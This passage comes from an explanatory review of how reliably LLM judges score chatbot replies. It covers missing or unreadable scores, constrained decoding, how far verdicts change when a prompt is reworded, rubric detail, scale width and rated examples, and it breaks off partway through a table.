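r × (1 − p) / √((1 − p)(1 + p·d²)) = r × √((1 − p) / (1 + p·d²)).

If the random scores have the same mean and variance as the judge's, the variance doesn't change, but the covariance still shrinks to (1 − p) times its original value, so the new correlation is (1 − p) × r.

Suppose a judge gives no readable score for 30% of replies, and its other scores have a correlation of 0.5, an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Filling the gaps with 4s (d = 0) lowers the correlation to 0.42, while filling them with 3s (d = 1) lowers it to 0.37. The middle of the scale lowers it more because this judge usually gives higher scores. Random scores with the judge's own mean and variance lower it to 0.35. Drawing whole numbers evenly from 1 to 5 lowers it further, to 0.28, because those numbers vary more and average 3.

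A constant does less damage than matched random scores unless the constant is far from the judge's mean (more than about 1.2 standard deviations in this example). Random scores also make the result vary from run to run, so a careful researcher would repeat the draw and average the results.

| Remedy | New correlation, if 30% fail at random | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the reply | 0.50, from fewer replies | Failures may not be random |
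| Retry | 0.50, if every retry works | The same failure may recur |
| Repair | 0.50, if every score is recoverable | The repairer may have to guess |
| Constant at the judge's mean | 0.42 | Creates a large block of ties |
| Constant one standard deviation away | 0.37 | Also shifts the judge's average |
| Random, same mean and variance | 0.35 | Result depends on the draw |
| Constrain the format | 0.35 to 0.50 | Forced answers may be guesses |

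The last range assumes that the forced answers have the same mean and variance as the others. If they are as accurate as the rest, the correlation does not fall, while pure guesses have the same effect as random scores. All these figures are for Pearson's correlation. Spearman's usually falls too, but when a constant replaces the unreadable answers, the size of the drop also depends on where the tied scores are in the ranking.

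The choice of replacement score hardly matters at the failure rates in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. When 2.6% of answers have no readable score, filling the gaps with either matched random scores or the judge's mean score lowers a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.49.

### When failures cluster on certain replies

The calculation above assumes that every reply is equally likely to cause a failure. If some replies are more likely to, dropping the failures can raise or lower the correlation. In the earlier example with five replies to the dinner question, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with people's scores. Its largest error was giving "I love cooking" a 4.0 where people gave it a 2. If the judge had refused to rate that reply and the researcher had dropped it, the correlation would have risen to 0.99. If the judge had instead failed on the beef lasagne, which it correctly placed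 last, the correlation would have fallen to 0.80.

Dropping the lasagne reply also raises the judge's average score from 3.6 to 4.25. If one chatbot had written all five replies, it would look better because it wrote one that the judge couldn't rate.

Failures to give a valid answer seem to cluster by topic. Bavaresco and colleagues got a valid answer from GPT-4o on only 35% of medical-safety items, compared with nearly all of the dialogue items. One judge in *JudgeSense* refused about a quarter of the requests to compare passages from a medical collection, while others refused none. Dropping refusals from a test of a health chatbot could therefore remove many of the conversations that matter most.

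Defective chatbot replies may also lead to missing scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had several judges rate an AI dental hygiene coach, and 35 of the coach's responses were cut off. The judge Gemma 4 31B scored only 32 of them for correctness and 30 for completeness, while every other judge scored all 35. The numbers are small, but all 35 responses came from one underlying model, so dropping the failures would have removed weak responses from that model alone.

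Failures can cluster even when nobody can find a pattern in them. Ayyagari identified no group of prompts behind the 24% failure rate, but most comparisons had at least nine readable verdicts out of ten. If each verdict had failed independently with a 24% chance, only about 27% of comparisons would have reached that level, so the failures must have been concentrated in a minority of comparisons.

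*Inside the Unfair Judge* argues that dropping judge answers that can't be read as scores is harmless, because they make up less than 3% of all answers and the mix of causes is similar for original and altered texts. The low rate is the stronger argument, because the mix of causes could be similar even if the judges failed mostly on bad replies.

When the failure rate is higher, researchers can report how much the failures could matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* first leaves out Gemini Flash's 153 unreadable answers, then counts them all as changed verdicts. If 10% of the 582 readable cases had changed, the result would range from 10% to 29%. Counting all the unreadable answers as unchanged would give a figure below 10%, so the full possible range is wider. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge's error rate rises from 4.72% to as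 much as 18.3% when every unreadable verdict counts as an error. Researchers can do the same for a correlation by calculating it without the unreadable answers, then again with deliberately bad scores in their place.

Comparing judges raises a further problem because each may fail on different replies. *OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges of replies in video conversations, using only the replies that all six had validly judged. That makes the comparison fair, but it may leave out the hardest replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues also use a shared set of items, and they add a second figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

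### Does forcing a format change the scores?

A judge may fail to return JSON even when the prompt asks for it. Constrained decoding enforces the required format by blocking every next token that would break it, so the model has to choose from the rest, as *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) explains. Suppose the judge's most likely first word for the risotto reply is "Great", at 60%, followed by "4" at 20% and "3" at 10%. If the program allows only the digits 1 to 5, the judge outputs 4.

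The answer is now readable, but the model's most likely continuation was still another line of chat. The 4 might be a sound rating or little more than a guess, and the failure rate no longer shows that anything is wrong. If the model's owner makes the probabilities available, checking how probable the permitted answers were before the program blocked the others would help show which it is.

Constrained decoding can greatly reduce the number of unreadable verdicts. When Ayyagari used it to require JSON with an explanation followed by a verdict, Gemini's failure rate fell from about 24% to nearly zero. The main experiment used the same approach for Gemini and a similar one for three Claude judges, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. Gemini could still have repeated itself inside the explanation, but Ayyagari suggests that the constraint also steered it away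 from doing so.

Enforcing the format doesn't always produce valid output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three models on extracting information from 115 audio sources, first with the required format only stated in the prompt, then with the provider also enforcing it. Enforcement raised the share of valid JSON by about 10 percentage points for two Gemini models, but GPT-5.4's share fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The accuracy of the extracted values changed little, by between −0.007 and +0.033.

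*Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that, with the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding on its tasks. In one of its set-ups, a first model reasons freely and a second model extracts the answer, with only the second constrained. A judge could work the same way, so that the format doesn't interfere with its reasoning. But both studies used general tasks rather than ratings. Ayyagari also cites Tam and colleagues (2024), who found that format restrictions can change how models behave on reasoning tasks.

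For judges, there is better evidence about the choice of scale than about JSON. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compared three judges using several scoring formats, including yes-or-no, five-point and 0-to-100 scales. The format explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the structure of the scores, such as how many distinct values the judges effectively used, while the choice of judge explained less than 0.5%. On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges made only 7% to 10% of the distinctions available. This fits the results from Qwen2.5-72B, whose scores were round numbers once constrained decoding had fixed the misread digits. The roundness may come from using a single written number instead of an average over probabilities, rather than from the constraint itself.

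None of these studies measured how constrained output affects a judge's agreement with people, because none ran the same judge on the same human-rated chatbot replies with and without it. Ayyagari comes closest to a comparison on judging, and found similar instability between repeated runs in free text and in enforced JSON. However, it measured the judge's agreement with itself, and the prompts differed slightly between the two formats. A researcher who switches to constrained output should therefore score some human-rated replies both ways before comparing new results with old ones.

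## How much does a verdict change when only the wording changes?

Rewording a judge prompt can change how stable the verdicts are without changing how well they agree with people's, or the reverse. In this invented example, a judge rates five replies with one prompt and then with two rewordings of it.

| Reply | People | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
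| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The second wording raises every score one point above the first wording's, and the third swaps the scores of replies 3 and 4, which people rated equally. Yet the Pearson correlation with people's ratings is 0.83 for all three wordings.

Whether a change in scores matters depends on how the scores are used. Raising every score by one point doesn't affect a comparison of two chatbots judged with the same prompt. But a rule that flags replies scoring below 3 would flag fewer of them, and a comparison with last month's scores would be skewed if those came from a differently worded prompt. If two replies swapped scores, a developer who reads individual verdicts to find the bad replies would be misled.

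### How often verdicts change with the same prompt

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so a test of rewording needs a baseline: how often a judge's verdicts match when the identical prompt is repeated. If they match 90% of the time with an identical prompt and 85% of the time with a reworded one, the rewording accounts for only about 5 of the 15 percentage points of disagreement.

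Ayyagari had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times with all settings fixed. The average flip rate, a measure of how often repeated verdicts differ, was 6% to 8% for Gemini and 3% for Haiku. Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 76% to 82% of comparisons, and Haiku did so in 92.5%. In the remaining comparisons, the flip rate was between 32% and 39%.

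In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 comparisons for each of 29 questions with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same question. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a minority of questions caused most of the flips. The rate reached 56% on the worst question; it could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the two judges' averages to 2.8% and 7.9%.

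These figures are probably higher than most users would see. Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, which may have caused some of the flips.

The judges also scored each answer separately, which is closer to rating a chatbot's reply. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. A single score therefore had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 could easily be noise.

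Yagubyan then tried a second wording on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per judge and wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Chance probably accounts for about one of those changes, since a 20-run majority differs from the 50-run majority around 3% of the time. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording changed.

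### Rewording yes-or-no questions about dialogue

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by researchers at the freelancing company Upwork, has the most direct evidence on chatbot replies. They took an existing prompt for each quality being judged and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings, which people reviewed. They gave all five versions to GPT-4o, a closed model, and four open-weight models, with the temperature almost at 0. Including other tasks, such as question answering and summarisation, the study covers 825 combinations of dataset, quality, judge and wording.

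The yes-or-no part uses 1,282 replies from four dialogue datasets. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed across the five wordings, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Each wording counts as a rater. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Quality | GPT-4o | Kimi-K2.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-VL 30B | GPT-oss-120B | Mean |
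|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Specific | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Understandable | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Overall quality | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Five runs with an identical prompt gave a kappa of 0.89, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement when the wording changes. The paper's headline result is a drop in kappa from 0.89 to 0.24, but the average in its results table is 0.40 across all tasks and 0.34 for the four dialogue qualities. No judge was consistently the most stable. GPT-oss-120B, for example, had the highest kappa for "understandable" and the lowest for "interesting".

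Randomness can reduce agreement as much as rewording can. When the researchers kept the prompt the same but raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39. A developer who runs a judge at that temperature may gain little from perfecting the wording unless they also average several runs.

The researchers also had ten people rate answers with the same reworded instructions, and report a kappa of 0.80. An ordinary kappa of 0.80 would make people much more stable than the judges, but the paper describes the human figures as normalised to run from 0 to 1, without explaining how. If the researchers rescaled the usual range of −1 to 1, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the gap is smaller.

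A low kappa can also make verdicts seem to change more often than they do. Suppose a model judges 100 replies under two wordings and calls 5 hard to understand each time, but only one reply is in both sets of 5. The verdicts match on 92 replies. But because nearly all the verdicts are "yes" under both wordings, they would be expected to match on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. This could well affect the kappa for "understandable", since most chatbot replies are easy to understand.

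The paper's raw figures leave it unclear how often rewording changes a verdict. The paper reports identical judgements for only 32% of yes-or-no items, but says the original wording matched the majority verdict of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. If "identical" means that all five wordings agreed, the other four must have differed from the majority at least 16% of the time on average, three times as often as the original. That is possible, but the paper doesn't report such a gap.

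Some of the other rewordings also change the question slightly, as with "interesting" and "interesting and compelling". The paper lists five prompts for relevance, though its results table has no row for it. One asks whether the reply is on-topic, and another asks whether it "appropriately" addresses the conversation. "I love cooking" arguably passes only the first test. Three people rated how far the two prompts in each pair asked for the same evaluation, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

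The prompts for rating replies from 1 to 10 differ even more. One lists creativity and depth as criteria, while another lists clarity and usefulness. The average kappa between these prompts was only 0.28, though some of the disagreement is reasonable because the instructions differ.

### What happened to correlations and rankings

Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation with human ratings. On Topical-Chat, the correlation was 0.49 for the best of the five wordings and 0.47 for the original, and the differences on two other datasets were 0.02 or less. Topical-Chat had only 60 replies, far too few to distinguish 0.49 from 0.47. The researchers found no wording that was consistently best, and no feature of the wording, such as its length or the role it gave the judge, that reliably made different models agree more.

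This fits the example at the start of the section, where scores changed and the correlation did not. But a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings is low enough that two sets of scores can both have it and still give different verdicts on many replies.

The researchers also tested whether rewording changed the ranking of four models. In one set of everyday conversations, the ranking was the same with all five wordings. In two other dialogue tests, about 10% of rank positions changed between wordings, sometimes including first place. When the judge rated factual answers to questions, 43% of positions changed, even though its scores on such tasks were generally more stable than its dialogue scores. The four models may have been almost equally accurate, so a few changed verdicts could reorder them.

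To reduce the effect of wording, the paper proposes running all five wordings and keeping a score only if more than half of them produce it. On Topical-Chat, this raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a plain average of the five. However, this method drops replies without a majority score, which are probably the hardest to judge. When the researchers kept those replies and gave them the average score, the correlation was 0.51, lower than with plain averaging. They also trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, which cut the average number of calls from five to about two.

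The paper doesn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so part of the improvement may come from repetition alone. It also doesn't measure how newer models respond to rewording. The kappa of 0.68 it reports between GPT-5.1's and GPT-4o's scores on dialogue measures only how much the two models agree.

### Subtracting the judge's own noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the effect of rewording from ordinary noise more carefully. Their benchmark, *JudgeSense*, has 880 items with human labels, and each judge rates every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. In one pair of prompts, the first asks whether a statement is factually correct and the second asks whether it is accurate. The loss caused by rewording is how far a judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings falls below its agreement when the same wording is repeated.

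The researchers tested 25 judges, all but one at temperature 0. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave a summary the same coherence score 99.2% of the time when the prompt was identical, but 77.2% when it was reworded, a loss of 0.220. The average losses were as follows.

| Task | Possible answers | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
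| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Choose the better of two answers | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss below 0.02 as unimportant in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. All four averages exceed it, but only the first two by enough to rule out chance. The 25 judges come from only eight developers, and the test allows for this because models from the same developer may share weaknesses and shouldn't count as fully separate evidence. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

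Neither larger nor newer judges were reliably more stable. Among three sizes of Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the loss didn't fall steadily with size on any task. The recent Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 0.062 on coherence, compared with 0.298 for an older Gemini Flash, but some other recent models did badly.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat agreement can make a noisy judge look better than it is. Suppose rewording changes a judge's favoured answer for a reply from "yes" to "no". The table shows the expected loss for three invented judges with different amounts of randomness.

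| Chance of "yes", first wording | Chance of "yes", second wording | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

For the second judge, two runs of the same wording agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whichever wording is used. Runs with different wordings agree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The favoured answer reverses in all three cases, but agreement falls less for a judge whose repeated runs already disagree often. In general, the expected drop in agreement is half the sum, over the possible answers, of the squared differences between their probabilities under the two wordings.

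The same thing happened with real judges. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave matching scores across wordings 66.8% of the time, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Llama's repeat agreement was perfect, so its loss was 0.332. DeepSeek's was only 63.0%, so its loss was 0.002, even though its scores changed slightly more often across wordings than Llama's. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude results with repeat agreement below 90% from their averages.

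Repeat agreement also depends on the software that runs the judge. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that handled 50 items at a time, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The loss from rewording also fell, from 0.206 to 0.124, even though the judge had become less reliable. Anyone who measures this loss should also report repeat agreement, and test the judge in the software that will run it.

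### Why coherence changed most

Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. If rewording moves a summary's score from 4 to 5, the verdict has changed, though both scores mean the summary is good. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and scores of 1 to 3 into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, or about 59%, because changes within each group no longer counted.

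The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factual statements, so the scale is only part of the explanation. A different cut-off between "high" and "low" would remove a different share of the loss. Merging the scores also doesn't make the judge more consistent. A yes-or-no judge might move from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one without changing its verdict, so small losses on two-answer tasks may hide some instability.

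These results are indirect evidence about dialogue, because *JudgeSense* contains no ratings of casual conversation and its coherence scores are for news summaries. It includes no OpenAI models because the researchers could access them only through a service that didn't let them fix the settings. Nobody independently checked that each pair of wordings describes the same judgement task, although all the prompts are public.

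Bellibatlu and colleagues also withdrew their first version after review. Its 75 items were written into the program's code, although the paper described them as coming from existing benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in the paired comparisons. One factuality prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so consistent judges looked inconsistent. The new version uses traceable items from existing datasets, shows each pair in both orders and has no reversed prompts. The researchers have released every judge's answers so others can check the results.

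### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Small edits to a prompt can affect a judge's ratings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made three altered versions of a prompt for rating Topical-Chat replies. One had typos, another had extra line breaks, and the third had five verbs or adjectives replaced with synonyms. Seven judges rated the replies with the original prompt and each altered version at temperature 0.

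Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here each reply has a hidden quality θ, which is the same for every version of the prompt. The probability that a reply receives a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Each version has its own α, and its own β for each score k. β is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring k or higher, so a version that makes the judge stricter has higher βs. α measures how sharply the judge separates replies just above that point from those just below it.

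Choi and colleagues use the fitted model to run two checks. For the first, they calculate how much hidden quality varies among replies with the same score under each version. They accept a standard deviation of this figure across versions of up to 10% of its mean. The second check is reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty. It should be at least 0.7.

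Only 2 of the 35 combinations of judge and reply quality passed both checks, both for groundedness, which is whether the reply uses a given fact. Every judge failed the reliability check for understandability, with values from 0.34 to 0.53, perhaps because nearly all the replies were understandable, which left little variation to detect. More detailed definitions of the qualities reduced the differences between versions in most cases.

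The first check doesn't count changed verdicts. If an edit raised every score by one point, the same replies would still be grouped together and the check would show no difference. There is also no baseline from repeating an identical prompt, so some of the variation may be noise. The printed prompt also gives the scale for naturalness, coherence and engagingness as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, which could make the judges less stable.

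The results support treating stability and agreement with people as separate measures. For engagingness, GPT-4o varied most between versions but had the second-highest correlation with human ratings, 0.46. Llama 4 Scout varied least but had a lower correlation, 0.34.

### Tests that found smaller changes

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a large Qwen3.5 model to classify the opinions a chatbot expressed in 300 conversations, then repeated the test with a different answer format and an instruction to reason before giving a verdict. The model gave the same verdict in 275 (92%) of the 299 conversations where both prompts produced valid answers. Different judge models agreed with one another 77% to 90% of the time, so in this test the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of prompt. Classifying an opinion may be easier than deciding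 how interesting a reply is.

In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), slightly changing the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes moved its scores by one point. But in 439 of 495 cases (89%), Gemini either matched the human score with both prompts or missed it with both. This measure of consistency is lenient. If the human score is 5, a judge that gives 2 with one prompt and 3 with the other counts as consistent, because it missed both times.

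*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined two open-weight models to find the circuit behind their ratings, meaning the internal connections that most affect the answer. The tasks included rating how grammatical a sentence is. Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using a different sample of sentences did. This suggests that the models process both wordings in much the same way, but the scores can still differ in borderline cases.

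### Could rigid scoring explain the changes?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. The study tested seven language models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, scoring programs usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. For open questions, they often extract an answer from the model's reply and compare it with the correct one. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it in an unexpected way.

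On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under this kind of scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the prompt. When an LLM judge compared the answers with the correct ones instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. For mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was about as consistent as the LLM judge.

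Rigid scoring had exaggerated the effect of the prompt, but the prompt still affected whether many answers were correct. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of the questions the model was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the tested models but kept the judge's instructions the same, so their results are good evidence about the tested models but leave the stability of judges mostly open. They also gave the judge the correct answer, so it only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. A judge rating a chatbot's reply usually has no correct answer to compare it with. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini gave similar results on one benchmark, but that tests a different model rather than a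 different wording.

The argument could still apply to judges. *JudgeSense* counts unreadable answers as disagreements, so a judge that sometimes ignores the requested format can seem more sensitive to wording than it is. But on the coherence task, at most 0.8% of any judge's answers were unreadable, far too few to explain an average loss of 0.181.

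## Which instructions and examples bring a judge closer to people?

Adding rated examples to a judge prompt for chatbot replies has raised agreement with people more than any other addition, though not for every judge. Detailed rubrics have raised agreement on some datasets and lowered it on others.

### Naming the quality and describing each score

If a prompt specifies only "quality", the judge isn't given the criteria the human raters used. It can also interpret a familiar word differently from the raters. For example, Mehri and Eskenazi gave the *USR* raters an unusually rigid definition of "interesting", and a judge without that definition may apply a looser one.

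In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) tested how much such detail helps. Their first prompt is an instruction to rate the quality of a text from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The second adds the name of one quality, such as coherence, without explaining it. The third adds a definition of that quality and a description of each score. They used eight datasets covering 34 qualities and calculated Pearson's correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings.

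| Judge | "Quality" only | Quality named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that more detailed rubrics improve agreement by at most 4% overall. The six judges' average agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.34 when the prompt named the quality to be judged, and to 0.36 with the full rubric, so about two-thirds of the gain came from naming the quality. The two smallest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05 from the full rubric, while Phi-3 lost 0.03. GPT-4 hardly changed, perhaps because it could already apply terms like "coherence" without a definition.

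On Topical-Chat, the one dialogue dataset, the average correlation was 0.421 with the vaguest prompt and 0.426 with each of the others. This may be because replies that are good in one respect are usually good in the rest, so it matters little which quality the prompt names. For groundedness, the full rubric lowered GPT-4's correlation from 0.365 to 0.318 and raised GPT-3.5's from 0.242 to 0.274, but with 360 rated replies, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.05. Across all eight datasets, the full rubric helped most with qualities related to engagement, such as empathy and surprise, which are more subjective than fluency.

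The researchers also scored each text without a prompt, using its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text. For qualities such as fluency and readability, perplexity matched people better than prompting did, with an average correlation of 0.51 against 0.44. On Topical-Chat its correlation was only 0.189, so for dialogue even the vaguest prompt was much better than none.

### When guidelines lower agreement

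Two studies of short stories found that detailed criteria made judges worse. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had four models rate 1,056 stories on six qualities, including coherence and surprise. One prompt asked for a rating and an explanation. Another added the five-level guidelines that the human raters had received. A 2 for surprise, for example, meant that the ending was easy to predict after a few sentences.

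The guidelines lowered the average system-level correlation (Kendall's tau) for every judge. It fell from 0.78 to 0.65 for StableBeluga 13B, from 0.63 to 0.45 for Llama 2 13B, from 0.55 to 0.44 for Mistral 7B and from 0.42 to 0.38 for ChatGPT. Correlations for single stories tended to fall too.

*Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller drop with ChatGPT. The usual prompt had a scale from 0 to 100 and described only the two ends. Replacing that scale with five levels, each with its own criteria, lowered Spearman's correlation from 0.499 to 0.461. Rephrasing or simplifying the usual prompt changed the correlation by less than 0.01.

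Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Five levels separate the stories less finely than a hundred, and the criteria may not match the standards the human raters applied. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the scale and the criteria changed together. But a mismatch in standards is plausible, since they took the five-level prompt from another paper.

Suppose a rubric for the dinner conversation gives a 5 only to replies that offer at least two dishes. The mushroom risotto reply can then score at most 4, however well it suits the guest. If the human raters weren't given that rule, a judge that follows it will agree with them less.

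Chhun and colleagues' experiment used the same guidelines the human raters had been given, but agreement still fell. One possible reason is that the raters didn't apply the guidelines consistently, so the guidelines may not describe how they actually scored. The reliability of their average ratings ranged from only 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The judges may also have been too weak to use the guidelines. People who checked 100 of StableBeluga's explanations found that 13% broke them. Murugadoss and colleagues also tested judges on HANNA, the same story dataset, and also took their rubrics from its guidelines. The full rubric raised their average correlation on it from 0.262 to 0.318. The two studies used different correlation measures and prompts, but Murugadoss and colleagues also used stronger judges, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

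Even a capable judge may not follow a clear instruction. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues told models to rate how well an argument was made, regardless of whether they agreed with it. The models still scored a bare assertion that fitted their training higher than a well-crafted argument against it.

### The order of the scores

The order in which a rubric lists its scores can affect which score a judge gives. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rating with a rubric to answering a multiple-choice question, where models often favour options in certain positions. Some judges favoured the first score on the list and others the last. When judges rated several qualities in one prompt, the order of the qualities also shifted the scores.

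Shuffling the rubric and averaging the results reduced this bias, and a few random orders were enough for most models. But this improved the correlation with human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias, probably because a slight bias towards one score hardly affects the ranking.

The labels on the scale can matter too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, lists the order of the rubric, the symbols used for the scores, and the scores attached to reference answers as sources of systematic distortion. Some models may also produce certain numbers more often than others, whatever they are rating. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a correction by Asato and colleagues, who estimated which numbers a model tends to produce by asking it for random ones, then adjusted the probabilities of its scores.

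### How wide should the scale be?

A wider scale lets a judge express smaller differences, but only if the judge uses the extra numbers consistently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on all three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, including MT-Bench, which contains chatbot answers to open-ended questions. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so they could express small differences even on the 0 to 5 scale.

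The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In their version, it estimates

variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance).

The "variance between raters" is the part that comes from one rater giving higher scores than another overall. Unlike Pearson's correlation, the ICC is therefore lower for a judge that is consistently too generous. When a rewording raised all five scores by one point in the earlier example, Pearson's correlation stayed at 0.83, but the ICC would fall from 0.85 to 0.73.

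The table compares the average score from the six models with the average from the students.

| Scale | ICC, all six benchmarks | ICC, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and the 0–10 scale did best on chatbot answers, but neither result is a strong reason to change an existing scale. With only 25 items, an ICC near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so the three MT-Bench figures could easily have been in a different order. The overall figures are higher partly because they combine very different tasks, such as spotting toxic text and comparing the meaning of sentences, on which models and people agreed closely.

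The students switched scales whenever the models did, so the results don't show which scale a judge should use when the human ratings already exist. But they do show that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. After Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common range, the ICC between a judge's MT-Bench scores on the three scales averaged 0.74, and it was only 0.48 for Mistral 7B. Some of this disagreement is probably random noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1, but without a baseline from repeating the same scale, we can't tell how much.

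Allowing fractional scores can help or hurt depending on the model. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested this on 2,780 journal articles that a researcher had rated from 1 to 4. When the prompt listed only the four whole numbers, Gemma 3 27B gave nearly every article a 3. Adding "or a value between" spread the scores out and raised the average correlation from 0.348 to 0.377. With ChatGPT 4.1-mini, however, prompts that invited fractions did worse.

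### Rated examples

Few-shot examples can convey what a rubric leaves out because they show the scores people gave. For instance, they may show that raters rarely used the top score or disliked long replies.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) tested the effect of giving a judge examples, using a conversation from a negotiation training course. At each of 23 turns, people rated two possible replies, one by a human scriptwriter and one by a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on similar conversations. Each of the 38 participants rated about half of the turns. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the same replies with no examples, three examples or six. The examples came from the start of the conversation or from random points in it. The table gives Pearson's correlation for overall quality.

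| Examples in the prompt | All replies | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.519 | 0.632 | −0.001 |
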